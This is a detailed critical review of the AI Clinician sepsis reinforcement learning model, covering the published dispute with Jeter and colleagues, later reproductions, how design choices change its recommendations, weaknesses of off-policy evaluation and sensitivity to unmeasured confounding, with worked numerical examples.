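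The example also shows a timing problem. The state should describe the patient before treatment, but the average includes two readings that the drug had already raised. The model therefore cannot distinguish pressure that was normal before the drug from pressure that was normal because of it.

Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise that later versions might change. They did not address the mixing of cause and effect. They argued instead that a program that quickly corrects low blood pressure would only copy what guidelines have recommended for decades, and would leave open how much fluid a patient needs, when to start a vasopressor and what pressure to aim for.

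*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* uses one-hour steps because doctors adjust these drugs continuously. It also cuts the 25 treatments to nine, since a difference of 100 mL matters little when the next decision is an hour away. Sun and Tang later measured the effect of step size directly. Shorter steps reduce the overlap between treatment and response, but they do not guarantee a sensible policy. The critics' re-run used one-hour steps, and its policy still left a patient with low blood pressure untreated.

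Jeter and colleagues added that giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure would be "universally iatrogenic", meaning the treatment itself would cause harm. The team replied that the right time to start a vasopressor was uncertain, and cited a randomized trial in which early norepinephrine improved the control of shock. But the trial studied patients with septic shock, so it is weak support for treating patients whose blood pressure is normal. Control of shock is also a short-term result, and the team elsewhere refused to use such results as a reward. They did accept that the AI Clinician "could have learnt some incorrect decisions in this first model".

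In a related objection, Jeter and colleagues argued that transitions between one state and the next cannot capture a patient's course over time, so the model would almost entirely ignore rare events such as a sudden collapse. The reply does not really answer this. Its section on states and transitions refers back to its explanation of the zero-drug value and says that knowing when not to give a drug is hard.

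### Survival as the only reward

Fluids and vasopressors correct blood pressure over minutes or hours, while the AI Clinician's reward depended on survival at 90 days. Jeter and colleagues argued that without short-term rewards, the system could not learn how the drugs relate to blood pressure.

They also accused the team of inconsistency, saying that in a recent *Nature Medicine* commentary the same authors had objected to missing short-term rewards. But the article Jeter and colleagues cite is by other people. The comment that Komorowski, Faisal and Celi had co-written for the journal that January warned instead that rewarding blood pressure alone might lead to harmful doses of vasopressor.

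Komorowski and colleagues defended the reward by citing the trial evidence behind their original choice, and added that another trial was testing whether some patients would do better with a target below 65 mmHg. They also wrote that experienced doctors often remind junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be best for the patient.

The team has the stronger case on the choice of goal. A reward for normal pressure would build in a target that the trials had not settled. The algorithm could in principle learn to correct low pressure without that reward, because mean arterial pressure (MAP) is part of the state. If low pressure leads to death more often, states with low pressure get lower values, and treatments that lead out of them get higher ones.

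A single reward at the end of the record gives little information about any one dose among many, and the critics' example of the untreated patient may reflect that. Small intermediate rewards are a possible compromise, but they have to measure the right thing. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling*, for example, rewards a falling SOFA score, but the score rises when a doctor starts a vasopressor, so the reward can penalize starting treatment.

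*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* instead derives the reward from clinical notes. Agreement with the resulting policy was more strongly associated with good recovery than agreement with policies based on other rewards, while the association with mortality was comparable. These are associations in past records, so they don't show that the new reward leads to better treatment.

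### Interpretability

In the abstract of the 2018 paper, the team claimed that the AI Clinician provided "individualized and clinically interpretable treatment decisions". Their evidence was two rankings of measurements by importance, one from random forests fitted to the doctors' decisions and the other from random forests fitted to the AI policy's decisions.

Jeter and colleagues objected that such rankings do not explain individual recommendations. They imagined a policy that follows the doctors for most patients but withdraws treatment from those with many chronic illnesses. The ranking would identify chronic illness as important without giving any medical reason for the doses. They also claimed that the two rankings should have been essentially identical and the differences were an artifact of the random forest method.

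Komorowski and colleagues were right about the last point. The two forests predict different things, because doctors sometimes gave a drug that the policy did not recommend and sometimes did not give one that it recommended, so the rankings can differ for good reasons. Komorowski's team also thought the imaginary policy supported their method, because a doctor would want to know that chronic illness was driving the decisions.

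But they agreed that the method "does not provide interpretability at the level of an individual patient". In doing so they conceded the main objection, since a doctor deciding whether to follow a dose recommendation needs reasons that apply to that particular patient. The paper's evidence supports only the weaker claim that the policy as a whole relies on sensible measurements.

### The eRI data

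The critics also questioned whether the eRI was a valid test. Jeter and colleagues calculated from the paper's flow chart that 83.5% of the eRI patients had sepsis, which they called absurd. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this calculation leaves out more than 900,000 patients who had not received antibiotics or had no sample taken for culture. The critics' figure comes from dividing the 107,450 patients with sepsis by the 128,630 who remained after these exclusions. Adding back 901,383 of the excluded patients raises the total to 1,030,013 and lowers the rate to about 10.4%. The high percentage was therefore the critics' mistake, although Komorowski's team agreed that the exclusions make the true rate impossible to calculate.

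Data quality is a more serious concern. The team had kept hospitals that averaged at least six records of fluids and vasopressors per patient per day, enough for one in each four-hour step. Jeter and colleagues noted that all six could fall within one step, leaving 20 hours without any. The Boston records were much denser, averaging 20.4 entries a day for fluids and 31.1 for vasopressors.

According to the reply, the eRI had more than 10,000 different labels for norepinephrine prescriptions, and many hospitals did not record infusion pump rates. Excluding those hospitals was reasonable, and the team had set the criteria in advance. But this does not resolve the problem of gaps at the remaining hospitals, because a daily average does not show how the entries were spread over the day. If a missing entry counts as a dose of zero, the patient will appear to match any policy that recommended zero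 at that step.

Jeter and colleagues also found that the dose-gap curves differed between the databases. In MIMIC-III, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received much less fluid than recommended, whereas in the eRI, patients could receive up to 1.2 litres less with no apparent effect on mortality. The critics took this as a sign that the AI Clinician did not work equally well in both databases, though they acknowledged that the curves do not adjust for how sick patients were.

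Komorowski and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the small MIMIC-III test set, which had 3,417 patients, compared with 80,257 in the eRI (the 2018 paper gives 79,073). Few of the MIMIC-III patients were at the extremes of the curve, so the curve is noisy there. They also argued that giving less fluid may in fact be harmless, and cited a feasibility trial whose results tended to favour restricting fluids.

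That second argument weakens their 2018 claim that mortality rose when patients received either more or less fluid than the policy advised. If patients did equally well on much less fluid than the AI Clinician recommended, the eRI data are not evidence that its recommended volume was best.

The team then pointed out that averaging dose gaps lets excesses and shortfalls cancel out, a flaw the critics had not raised. Their new curves avoid this by adding up the absolute differences over the whole stay, but they introduce a different distortion by partly sorting patients by length of stay. A vasopressor dose that is off by 0.1 µg/kg/min at every step adds up to 0.3 over three steps and 1.8 over 18.

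### The code

The 2018 paper, published online on 22 October, listed the code as available on request. Jeter and colleagues asked for it on 31 October. The team replied that it would appear on a website, and Faisal sent a link on 4 February 2019, 96 days after the request. Jeter and colleagues' preprint came out four days later. It still contains the complaint that the authors "have yet to provide access", followed a few lines later by a note that the link had arrived.

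Komorowski and colleagues said they set up a public page because so many people had asked for the code. It went online in January, and they then wrote to everyone who had asked. The main script on Imperial College London's page has "111118" in its file name. If this is a date, a version existed on 11 November 2018, about 12 weeks before the critics received the link. This delay is hard to reconcile with the reply's statement that the methods "were and are fully open and transparent", though it had ended before the critique appeared.

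Jeter and colleagues also doubted that anyone could rebuild the exact cohort, because so much depends on how researchers handle missing values and choose among the many infusions in MIMIC-III. The AI Clinician team had published the patients' identification numbers, but these don't show how to process the patients' data. The concern about processing had some basis, because Subramanian and Killian list "numerous bug fixes" among the changes in their later Python version.

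The paper's main result is still harder to check. The reply describes the datasets as publicly accessible, which is true of MIMIC-III, but the public can obtain only a subset of the eRI. Outsiders with the code can therefore train new policies on MIMIC-III, but they cannot recalculate the value of 84.5 from the full set of patients used to calculate it.

### Interests on both sides

Komorowski and colleagues declared their interests at the end of their reply. Omar Badawi worked for Philips Healthcare, the company behind the eRI, and Celi received funding from the company. Faisal had received funding from Fresenius Kabi, which sells intravenous fluids and infusion pumps. Gordon had received speaker fees, consulting fees or grants from eight companies, including Baxter, another maker of intravenous fluids. Komorowski had no competing financial interests. The team had made the same disclosures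 in the 2018 paper.

The critique has no such declaration, and the team remarked that open dialogue requires one from all parties. Jeter and colleagues write "At point85 we'd say no" and published their code under the name point85AI, but they do not explain what point85 is or whether it had a commercial purpose.

Shamim Nemati, the critique's last author, also had an academic interest in the subject. In *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford used deep reinforcement learning to learn how to dose heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from an earlier version of the same Boston database. This made him a potential competitor of the AI Clinician team, but he did not oppose the approach. In the critique, he and his co-authors call reinforcement learning generally appropriate for building tools that help doctors treat patients whose condition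 keeps changing.

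## Attempts to reproduce the policy and test its design choices

After the code went online in early 2019, other groups could retrain the policy on the same Boston records. Jeter and colleagues had changed the cohort and the time step in their re-run, so its odd recommendations might have come from those changes rather than the AI Clinician's method. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, came closer to reproducing the policy by following the published code on the same version of MIMIC-III. Most later studies kept the database and the grid of 25 treatments but replaced the learning method, so they test the design choices more than the policy itself.

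### A reproduction from the published code

The code takes data from 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to 52 hours after it, up to 20 steps per patient, while the 2018 paper gives 24 and 48 hours, or 18 steps. The code also uses 47 variables instead of 48, leaving out a score of earlier illnesses. Ji and colleagues ended up with 20,090 admissions, about 3,000 more than the paper's 17,083, and do not explain the difference.

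Their method uses the transition probabilities behind the policy to simulate patients. Each simulation starts from a real patient's state and repeatedly draws the next state under the AI policy until the patient survives or dies, or 20 steps have passed. The researchers compared five simulations for each patient with the patient's real course, including the doctors' notes. The two cases they describe are deliberately extreme, because they picked patients for whom the policy recommended unusually aggressive treatment or the model predicted a far better outcome than the real one.

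One was a woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery. Twenty hours into her stay, her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced her fluids and vasopressors. Radiology notes included signs of fluid in the lungs, and the doctors were using diuretics to remove fluid. She went home in good condition on the fifth day after surgery. Under the policy, she would have received 848 mL of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min, although the typical measurements in her state were mostly normal. Ji and colleagues think this would probably have increased her risk of fluid overload.

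This advice was based on six cases. Her state occurred 632 times in the training data. Doctors most often gave 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. They did so 161 times, and 13 of those patients (8%) died. They gave the recommended treatment six times, and all six patients survived. If its true mortality were also 8%, all six would still survive about 60% of the time. The code removes treatments that doctors gave fewer than five times in a state, so this one was narrowly kept.

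The policy often recommended treatments that doctors had rarely given. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states in which doctors had chosen the recommended treatment least often, which account for 26.2% of the transitions in the training data. On average, the recommended treatment had 6.4 records per state, and the doctors' most common choice had 154.5. That common choice included no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, but the policy recommended one in 87 of them. In 49, the recommended dose was in the upper half of the non-zero range.

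Small samples may therefore explain part of the AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors. Twenty of the 25 treatments include a vasopressor, yet doctors gave one in only 17% of time steps, so most of the rarely used treatments include a vasopressor. Chance makes some of these treatments look much better than they are and others much worse. Policy iteration picks the treatment with the highest estimated value in each state, so it favors the overestimated ones.

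The other patient had collapsed because of a large lung tumour, with pneumonia and fluid around the lung. His doctors gradually reduced his vasopressors, but 12 days after his recorded data ended they switched to comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. In all five simulated courses, he was treated with sparing use of fluids and vasopressors and was alive at 90 days. That outcome is not credible for a man with an untreated tumour, and Ji and colleagues suggest that the state may need to include such diagnoses.

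Neither case proves that the published policy would have given the same advice. Ji and colleagues trained a new policy, and Gottesman and colleagues had found that new clusterings often change individual recommendations. The counts across 100 states are stronger evidence because they come from the same rules for choosing treatments.

### Simulated patients who leave too soon

Two of the lung cancer patient's simulated courses ended after four hours and another after 12, although an average stay in intensive care lasts 3.3 days. Ji and colleagues simulated patients under the doctors' own treatment to find out whether the policy or the model was causing the short stays. Short stays were again too common. The distribution of lengths of stay is roughly bell-shaped in the records, but in the simulation it falls steadily from the first step.

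They attribute this to how the code handles the time limit. Many patients are still in intensive care at step 20, when their data stop. The code adds one more transition for each of them, straight to 90-day survival or 90-day death. Because the model does not track time, it spreads these exits over the earlier steps.

A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. If every stay had the same chance of ending at each step, and the average stay were the 14.4 steps Komorowski and colleagues reported for their data, that chance would be 1/14.4, or 6.9%. A quarter of patients would leave within the first four steps, and nearly a quarter would stay beyond step 20. The average would still be right, so the team's 2019 check of average length of stay could miss the problem, as Ji and colleagues point out.

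The false exits also distort the model's predictions about drugs. If a patient is on a large dose of norepinephrine at step 20 and survives after two more weeks of care, the data record the patient as going directly from that dose to survival. The next table gives the share of surviving patients who were on a vasopressor when their course ended. A large dose is again one in the upper half of the non-zero range.

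| Courses ending in survival | Any vasopressor | Large dose |
|---|---|---|
| Training records that end in discharge (8,271) | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Training records cut off at the time limit (1,714) | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Simulations under the AI policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

Doctors wean patients off vasopressors before discharging them from intensive care, so the last row describes something that rarely happens. A policy that gives more vasopressors would be expected to produce some increase, but the AI Clinician gave them in only 30% of time steps in the eRI. The time limit may not be the only cause. Riachi and colleagues describe an experiment in which hidden confounders in the data also led a model to predict discharges wrongly.

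This error affects the policy, because policy iteration used the faulty transition probabilities to choose treatments. It does not directly affect the estimate of 84.5, because weighted importance sampling (WIS) uses the outcomes of real patients. The original policy presumably has the same error, since the error comes from the published code.

### When the state includes the effect of the treatment

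Ji and colleagues suspect that the four-hour step also contributes. A patient may need a vasopressor only at the start of a window and be stable by its end, but the data record the highest dose for the whole window. The window's measurements can reflect the drug's effect, which distorts what the model learns about when to give it.

Suppose 200 patients have low blood pressure at the start of a four-hour window. Doctors give 100 of them a vasopressor in the first hour. Blood pressure recovers in 70 of these patients, so their four-hour average is normal, and 7 of them die. It stays low in the other 30, and 18 die. The 100 patients who don't get the drug also stay low, and 40 die. Another 100 patients have normal pressure throughout and get no drug, and 12 die. The table shows what a model would learn from these invented figures.

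| | Low pressure, vasopressor | Low pressure, no drug | Normal pressure, vasopressor | Normal pressure, no drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State from the same window | 18 of 30 died (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| State from before the treatment | 25 of 100 died (25%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | No patients | 12 of 100 (12%) |

In this example, the drug cuts mortality from 40% to 25% in patients with low blood pressure. When the patient's state is taken from the same time window as the treatment, the model learns to withhold the drug from these patients because, of those treated, only the ones who didn't respond still count as having low pressure. It also learns to give the drug to patients with normal pressure. Both errors resemble behaviour that critics reported in re-created versions of the AI Clinician, though other faults could also cause them.

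Two groups used different methods to put the measurements before the treatment. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, moved the boundaries of the windows. If a doctor starts a drug at 2.75 hours, the window ends there, and later measurements go into the next one. They call this step necessary but rare in the field. Sun and Tang kept fixed windows and paired the state at the end of one window with the treatment given in the next.

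Pairing each state with the treatment given in the next window can introduce confounding. In a four-hour scheme, the doctor may be reacting to a drop in blood pressure that happened after the state was recorded and that the state therefore does not include. Shorter steps reduce this confounding because the state is recorded closer to the moment of decision.

Sun and Tang took their timing from *Off by a Beat*, a 2025 workshop paper by Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the software vendor OwnYourAI's summary of a later version, the misalignment affects over 80% of the existing literature and leads to inappropriate recommendations in nearly half of patient states. Both figures are second-hand, and the latter depends heavily on what counts as inappropriate.

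Fixed windows cause another problem because doctors do not make decisions on a schedule. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) used a simulated trial to study policies trained on evenly spaced data. Such policies can be optimal only for that schedule and adapt poorly when the intervals vary. An evaluation on records divided into the same windows cannot detect this problem. The AI Clinician's test on the eRI hospitals had this limitation because it also used four-hour steps. The evidence comes from simulation, so the size of the effect on a sepsis policy is unknown.

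### Changing one choice at a time

Lu and colleagues studied how much a policy's advice depends on design choices that researchers could reasonably make either way. Their baseline was a deep Q-network of the kind Raghu and colleagues had used, not a reproduction of the AI Clinician. It used one-hour steps and data from 7,956 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, all admitted between 2008 and 2012, when the database recorded treatments in more detail. A second neural network summarized each patient's history as the state.

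They compared the doses the policies recommended instead of relying on estimated values, which they considered too variable and possibly biased. This comparison shows whether two policies differ, but not which is better.

Leaving earlier treatment out of the state had the clearest effect. The policy then recommended a vasopressor at every time step. Its vasopressor recommendations rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 and its fluid recommendations by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1. Lu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this happens because patients who have already had a lot of fluid are less likely to get more and also tend to do worse. If the state omits the earlier fluid, the model attributes these bad outcomes to the decision to give no more. Other deep Q-network studies of sepsis had made the same omission. The AI Clinician's state includes some treatment history, such as the fluid balance since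 admission, so it should have a milder form of the problem.

Four-hour steps also made the baseline policy more aggressive than one-hour steps did. It recommended a vasopressor 40% more often and fluid alone 34% less often. But this result depended on the type of network that summarized each patient's history. With another common type, four-hour steps increased overall fluid use by 20% and more than doubled use of the maximum fluid dose. Lu and colleagues knew of no medical or statistical reason to prefer either network.

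They also varied the reward. The baseline reward at each step was the fall in the log-odds of death,

r = log[f / (1 − f)] − log[f′ / (1 − f′)]

where f is the predicted probability of dying within 30 days and f′ is the same prediction one step later. If the woman with pneumonia goes from a predicted 30% to 20%, the reward is 0.54. Added up without discounting, these rewards equal the fall in log-odds from the start of the record to its end. The policy therefore aims to make patients look better to a prediction model at the end of 72 hours, which is not quite the same as saving their lives.

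Intermediate rewards need not change the goal. Riachi and colleagues cite a proof that researchers can add a term of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to a survival reward without changing which policy is best. Φ can be any score of the patient's state, such as a predicted risk. Along a patient's course, each positive term cancels the discounted negative term of the next step, so a policy gains nothing from improving the score for a while and then losing it again. A reward that replaces survival with predicted risk has no such guarantee. Riachi and colleagues add that the prediction itself reflects how doctors treated patients in the past, so it may be wrong for patients under a new policy.

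When Lu and colleagues switched to rewards that combined long-term survival with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, the policies recommended high fluid doses more often, and in one version the policy recommended the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time. The recommendations also varied more between training runs. These results give some support to Jeter and colleagues' complaint that a late reward carries too little information about individual doses, but they do not show that the short-term reward led to better treatment.

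Even with identical data and settings, the results depended on the random seed used in training. Runs with similar estimated values recommended vasopressors at quite different rates. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same instability in policies built on clusters, so replacing the clusters with a neural network does not remove it. If these policies all have about the same estimated value, that value cannot be used to choose between them.

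The policies also recommended questionable treatment for both the least and the most severely ill patients. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, two of the policies recommended a vasopressor five to seven times as often as the doctors gave one. For the sickest patients, the doctors commonly gave the maximum dose of both drugs, but the policies rarely recommended it. Lu and colleagues suggest that the networks were extrapolating to treatments that rarely appear in the records, or that they had not properly adjusted for how ill the patients were.

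Lu and colleagues suggested comparing many settings in realistic simulations, where researchers would know the true value of each policy. Researchers could also train policies under a range of settings, find the situations in which they broadly agree, and have doctors and epidemiologists examine those recommendations separately. This would protect against arbitrary choices, but not against a confounder that biases every version in the same way.

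### Time steps of one to eight hours

In November 2025, Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours while keeping everything else fixed, including the patients used for testing, which Lu and colleagues had not done. They altered the original pipeline considerably. They selected 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III following the cohort code by Subramanian and Killian, used a neural network to summarize each patient's history, and limited the learning method to treatments that doctors had used often enough in similar patients. That limit addresses the rare treatments that Ji and colleagues had criticized.

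Sun and Tang defined the fluid levels in mL per hour because 300 mL is a high rate over a one-hour step but a low one over eight hours. To compare policies on the same test data, they translated recommendations between step sizes. When they tested a four-hour recommendation on one-hour data, they applied it to each of the four hours. To test a one-hour recommendation on four-hour data, they repeated it four times, added up the fluid and took the highest vasopressor level.

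Sun and Tang scored a survivor 100 and a patient who died 0, with no discounting in the evaluation, so a policy's value is the estimated percentage of survivors. The doctors scored 94.09, in line with the cohort's mortality of 5.9%. Mortality in the AI Clinician's cohort was much higher, at 18.9%, mainly because that figure counts deaths up to 90 days, while Sun and Tang counted survival to discharge or to the end of the record.

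For each step size, the researchers trained policies with five random starts and eight settings for how closely the policy had to follow the doctors. They then plotted each policy's estimated value against its effective sample size. At every step size, the estimated values were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and declined as it grew.

Such a pattern would appear even if no policy were better than the doctors. With a mortality of 5.9%, there is a 54% chance that ten randomly chosen patients all survive, so an estimate based on ten patients will often be exactly 100. Among dozens of policies, some will have such an estimate, and a researcher who picks the highest value will choose one of them. The AI Clinician team took a similar risk when it selected from 500 models.

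Sun and Tang guarded against this by setting a minimum effective sample size, which they chose by hand for each step size. The table shows the selected policies from one version of their method, each tested on data with its own step size. The test set has about 2,750 stays.

| Time step | Estimated survival (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 (93.47–97.90) | 48 |
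| 2 hours | 95.16 (92.64–97.11) | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.92 (92.53–96.73) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 94.06 (92.00–95.71) | 306 |

All four intervals include the doctors' 94.09. Even among these selected policies, the estimate falls as the number of patients behind it rises.

Sun and Tang report 32 combinations of learning method, policy step and test step. The 95% interval for the WIS estimate includes the doctors' value in 29 of them and lies entirely above it in three. In two of those three, the lower bound is at most 0.1 points above the doctors' value, a difference well within the uncertainty of that value. The third has a lower bound of 95.39 and is harder to dismiss, but one clear result among 32 is weak evidence. Another policy had an estimate of 96.88, with an interval from 91.58 to 99.89, but its effective sample size was only 2.19.

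Sun and Tang also used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the return under the new policy, and got values between about 92 and 98. The intervals are very narrow, but several do not contain their own estimates, so their narrowness is not a reason to trust the results.

Sun and Tang conclude that policies with steps of one or two hours were the most stable and performed best overall. The evidence for a difference in performance is weak. They selected a separate policy for each pair of policy step and test step. One version of their method produced four policies for one-hour data. Of these, the policy with four-hour steps had the highest value, 97.58, but also the smallest effective sample size, and all the intervals overlapped. On four-hour data, the one-hour and two-hour policies both scored 94.87. The timing of measurements and treatments is therefore a stronger argument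 for shorter steps than these scores are.

Without discounting, the 2018 AI Clinician values of 84.5 and 56.9 correspond to an advantage over the doctors of about 14 percentage points in mortality. Sun and Tang required their policies to stay closer to ordinary practice and discarded those whose scores depended on very few patients. Most of the policies they selected were within about two points of the doctors. Part of this smaller difference is unavoidable, because a policy could save at most 5.9 patients in 100 in their cohort.

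A policy can have a similar score without treating patients as doctors do. For most of the policies, the most common recommendation was no vasopressor and little fluid, but Sun and Tang write that the policies' doses were distributed substantially differently from the doctors' and that this may limit their clinical use.

### Random policies and conflicting estimates

Researchers can test an evaluation method by applying it to a policy that cannot be good. Riachi and colleagues discuss a 2019 study by Cheng and others on when to order laboratory tests for patients with sepsis or kidney failure. Cheng's team used a version of WIS to compare their policy with the doctors' decisions and with three policies that ordered tests at random. The random policies often scored higher than the doctors. One random policy ordered a test only 1% of the time, less often than the doctors, yet appeared to gain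 more information from testing.

This is impossible, and Riachi and colleagues suspect that the cause is a poor estimate of the doctors' behaviour. Doctors order no test at most time steps, so a poorly fitted model may predict a very low chance of ordering in every state. Suppose doctors order a test for 10% of the patients in some state, but the model predicts 1%. For a policy that orders 1% of the time, each ordered test should have a weight of 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. Using the model's prediction makes the weight 0.01/0.01, or 1, so the evaluation gives the information from tests ten times the weight it should. Vasopressors are also uncommon in sepsis records, so an evaluation of sepsis treatment can have the same error.

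Different estimators can also give conflicting results for the same policy. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, trained another deep Q-network and reported that it beat the doctors on every measure.

| Estimator | New policy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 |
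| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 |

The new policy scores 0.3 to 0.66 points higher, but its own estimated value varies by more than 9 points depending on the estimator. All three estimates favor the new policy, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem because they depend on the same records and would share any confounding.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), a paper on the programme of a medical informatics conference in November 2026, goes further, claiming in its abstract that fitted Q-evaluation and another standard measure assess only how well a policy imitates doctors. This is too strong as a general statement, because fitted Q-evaluation also estimates the value of policies that depart from doctors' decisions. But where the records contain few examples of such departures, the estimate relies more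 on the fitted model than on patient data.

### Recurring results and other databases

Two results recur across different learning methods. Several policies recommended vasopressors for patients who were not very ill. Ji and colleagues found this with the original code, and Lu and colleagues found it with a neural network and one-hour steps. Several policies also recommended less for the sickest patients than doctors gave, as Raghu and colleagues and Gottesman and colleagues had already reported. The exact doses were much less stable, changing with the clustering, the type of network, the reward, the time step and the random start.

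A finding that recurs across studies of the same dataset is weaker evidence than one that recurs in independent samples. Sun and Tang list 13 studies of reinforcement learning for sepsis, from 2017 to 2025, and all of them used MIMIC-III. If the sickest patients in this Boston dataset died despite aggressive treatment, every method that fails to adjust for this will undervalue aggressive treatment. Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, stayed closer to the AI Clinician's method than most, but they also used MIMIC-III. They applied policy iteration to 20,496 admissions to compare a model that used only heart and breathing measurements with models that used other variables.

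*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) turned patient data of this kind into a public test environment for learning algorithms. According to Sun and Tang, the environment has 715 states, the usual 25 treatments and data from about 18,000 patients. An algorithm can try any treatment and get a simulated outcome, so researchers can measure a policy's value directly, without importance weights. That value is correct only for the simulated patients. If the transition probabilities contain an error, such as too many early discharges, an algorithm could earn a high score by exploiting it. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the environment to guide medical practice.

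Transfer to another hospital system is a harder test. In *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model for optimizing haemodynamic treatment* (2020), Roggeveen, El Hassouni and colleagues trained their own model and tested it across the Atlantic on data from Amsterdam. Because they used a different model, the study does not show whether the AI Clinician's recommendations would transfer. Off-policy scores would also have the same weaknesses on the Amsterdam data as on the Boston data. In a 2024 follow-up, *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, most of the same team worked on new ways to design rewards and evaluate policies, and wrote that bedside decision support of this kind was "still far from reality".

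The 2025 study *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, by Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues including Komorowski, examined the AI Clinician's use in emergency departments, where doctors make many of the pivotal early decisions about sepsis. They asked whether the data there are adequate for such a model. Doubt is reasonable because the state the AI Clinician assigns to a patient is sensitive to missing values, and a patient who has just arrived has had few tests.

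## Whether unrecorded causes of treatment could explain the result

Any estimate of the AI Clinician's value from past records assumes that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome, which statisticians call the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Shorter time steps and larger databases would not settle whether this assumption holds. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) defines it for repeated decisions as meaning that, among patients with the same recorded history, the treatment a doctor chose is unrelated to how the patients would have fared under each possible treatment.

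Doubly robust methods and fitted Q-evaluation need this assumption, as weighted importance sampling (WIS) does, because they estimate the effect of a treatment from the patients who happened to get it. The AI Clinician needs a stronger version. It represents a patient's state as one of 750 clusters, so patients in the same cluster must be comparable regardless of what happened to them earlier.

Unrecorded confounders could bias the 2018 paper's estimate of 84.5 for the AI policy. They have little effect on its estimate of 56.9 for the clinicians' policy, because every patient in the records received the clinicians' treatment.

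### What the recorded state leaves out

A confounder must affect both the treatment and the outcome. A factor that affects only the outcome makes an estimate noisier but does not bias it. If one doctor's preference for early norepinephrine affects only the treatment, it is even useful, because similar patients then receive different treatments. The AI Clinician's 48 variables are mostly vital signs, laboratory values and patient characteristics, and they omit several plausible confounders.

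| Unrecorded factor | Possible effect on treatment | Effect on outcome | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin or a patient who looks very ill | Doctors start a vasopressor sooner | More deaths | Vasopressors look worse than they are |
| Surgery or drainage at the source of infection | Doctors soon lower the doses | Fewer deaths | Low doses look better than they are |
| Early, effective antibiotics | The same team also gives fluid early | Fewer deaths | Early fluid looks better than it is |
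| Agreed limits on care | Doctors do not raise the doses | More deaths | Low doses look worse than they are |

Some of the errors raise the AI policy's score and others lower it, so nobody can predict the net effect. Limits on care would probably raise the score, because the policy recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. The 2018 team excluded patients who had come off a vasopressor shortly before death, but not those whose doctors never started one because of such a limit.

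Namkoong and colleagues also list earlier illnesses as a possible unrecorded cause of treatment. Many emergency patients have no previous record at the hospital that treats them. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the first antibiotics. The AI Clinician's score for earlier illnesses can include only recorded ones.

Clustering also discards some recorded information, such as differences in lactate between patients in the same cluster, but researchers can check whether this loss confounds the result. If doctors gave more vasopressor to the patients with higher lactate within a cluster, and those patients also died more often, the clustering has hidden a confounder that a finer state could restore. Researchers can't run this check for mottled skin because the database doesn't record it.

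Even with complete records, it may be unclear what the state should include. Gottesman and colleagues ask whether predicting the response to a vasopressor requires only the last dose, the total dose so far, or every dose, and answer that it depends on the clinical problem. The neural networks in later studies can keep more of this history than clusters do, but they cannot recover information that nobody recorded.

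The missing factors may matter little. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, reasonably argue that electronic records contain the most important influences on treatment, such as vital signs, which limits how much the rest can matter. Analysts can quantify this argument with a sensitivity analysis, in which they assume a limit on the influence of any unrecorded factor and calculate the worst result still consistent with the data.

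### The worst case for one decision

In an invented example, doctors decide once whether to give a vasopressor to each of 1,000 patients in the same state. They give it to 300, of whom 60 die (20%). Of the other 700, 182 die (26%). The drug appears to prevent six deaths per 100 patients.

The records would be exactly the same as before if the drug did nothing. In that case, 242 of the 1,000 patients would die with or without it, and 758 would live. Doctors would have given it to 60 of the 242 (24.8%) and to 240 of the 758 (31.7%), perhaps because some of the dying patients had limits on their care. Having records for a million patients instead of 1,000 would not help to tell the two explanations apart.

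Bruns-Smith and Zhou express the limit in terms of odds, the probability of getting a treatment divided by the probability of not getting it:

1/Γ ≤ odds(a | s, u) / odds(a | s) ≤ Γ

Here a is the treatment, s the recorded state and u the unrecorded factor. Γ (capital gamma, unrelated to the discount factor) is the most by which u can multiply or divide the odds of treatment. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the example, the odds of getting the drug are 300/700, or 0.43, for all patients and 60/182, or 0.33, for those who will die. These odds differ by a factor of 1.3, so Γ = 1.3 is enough to make a useless drug look good.

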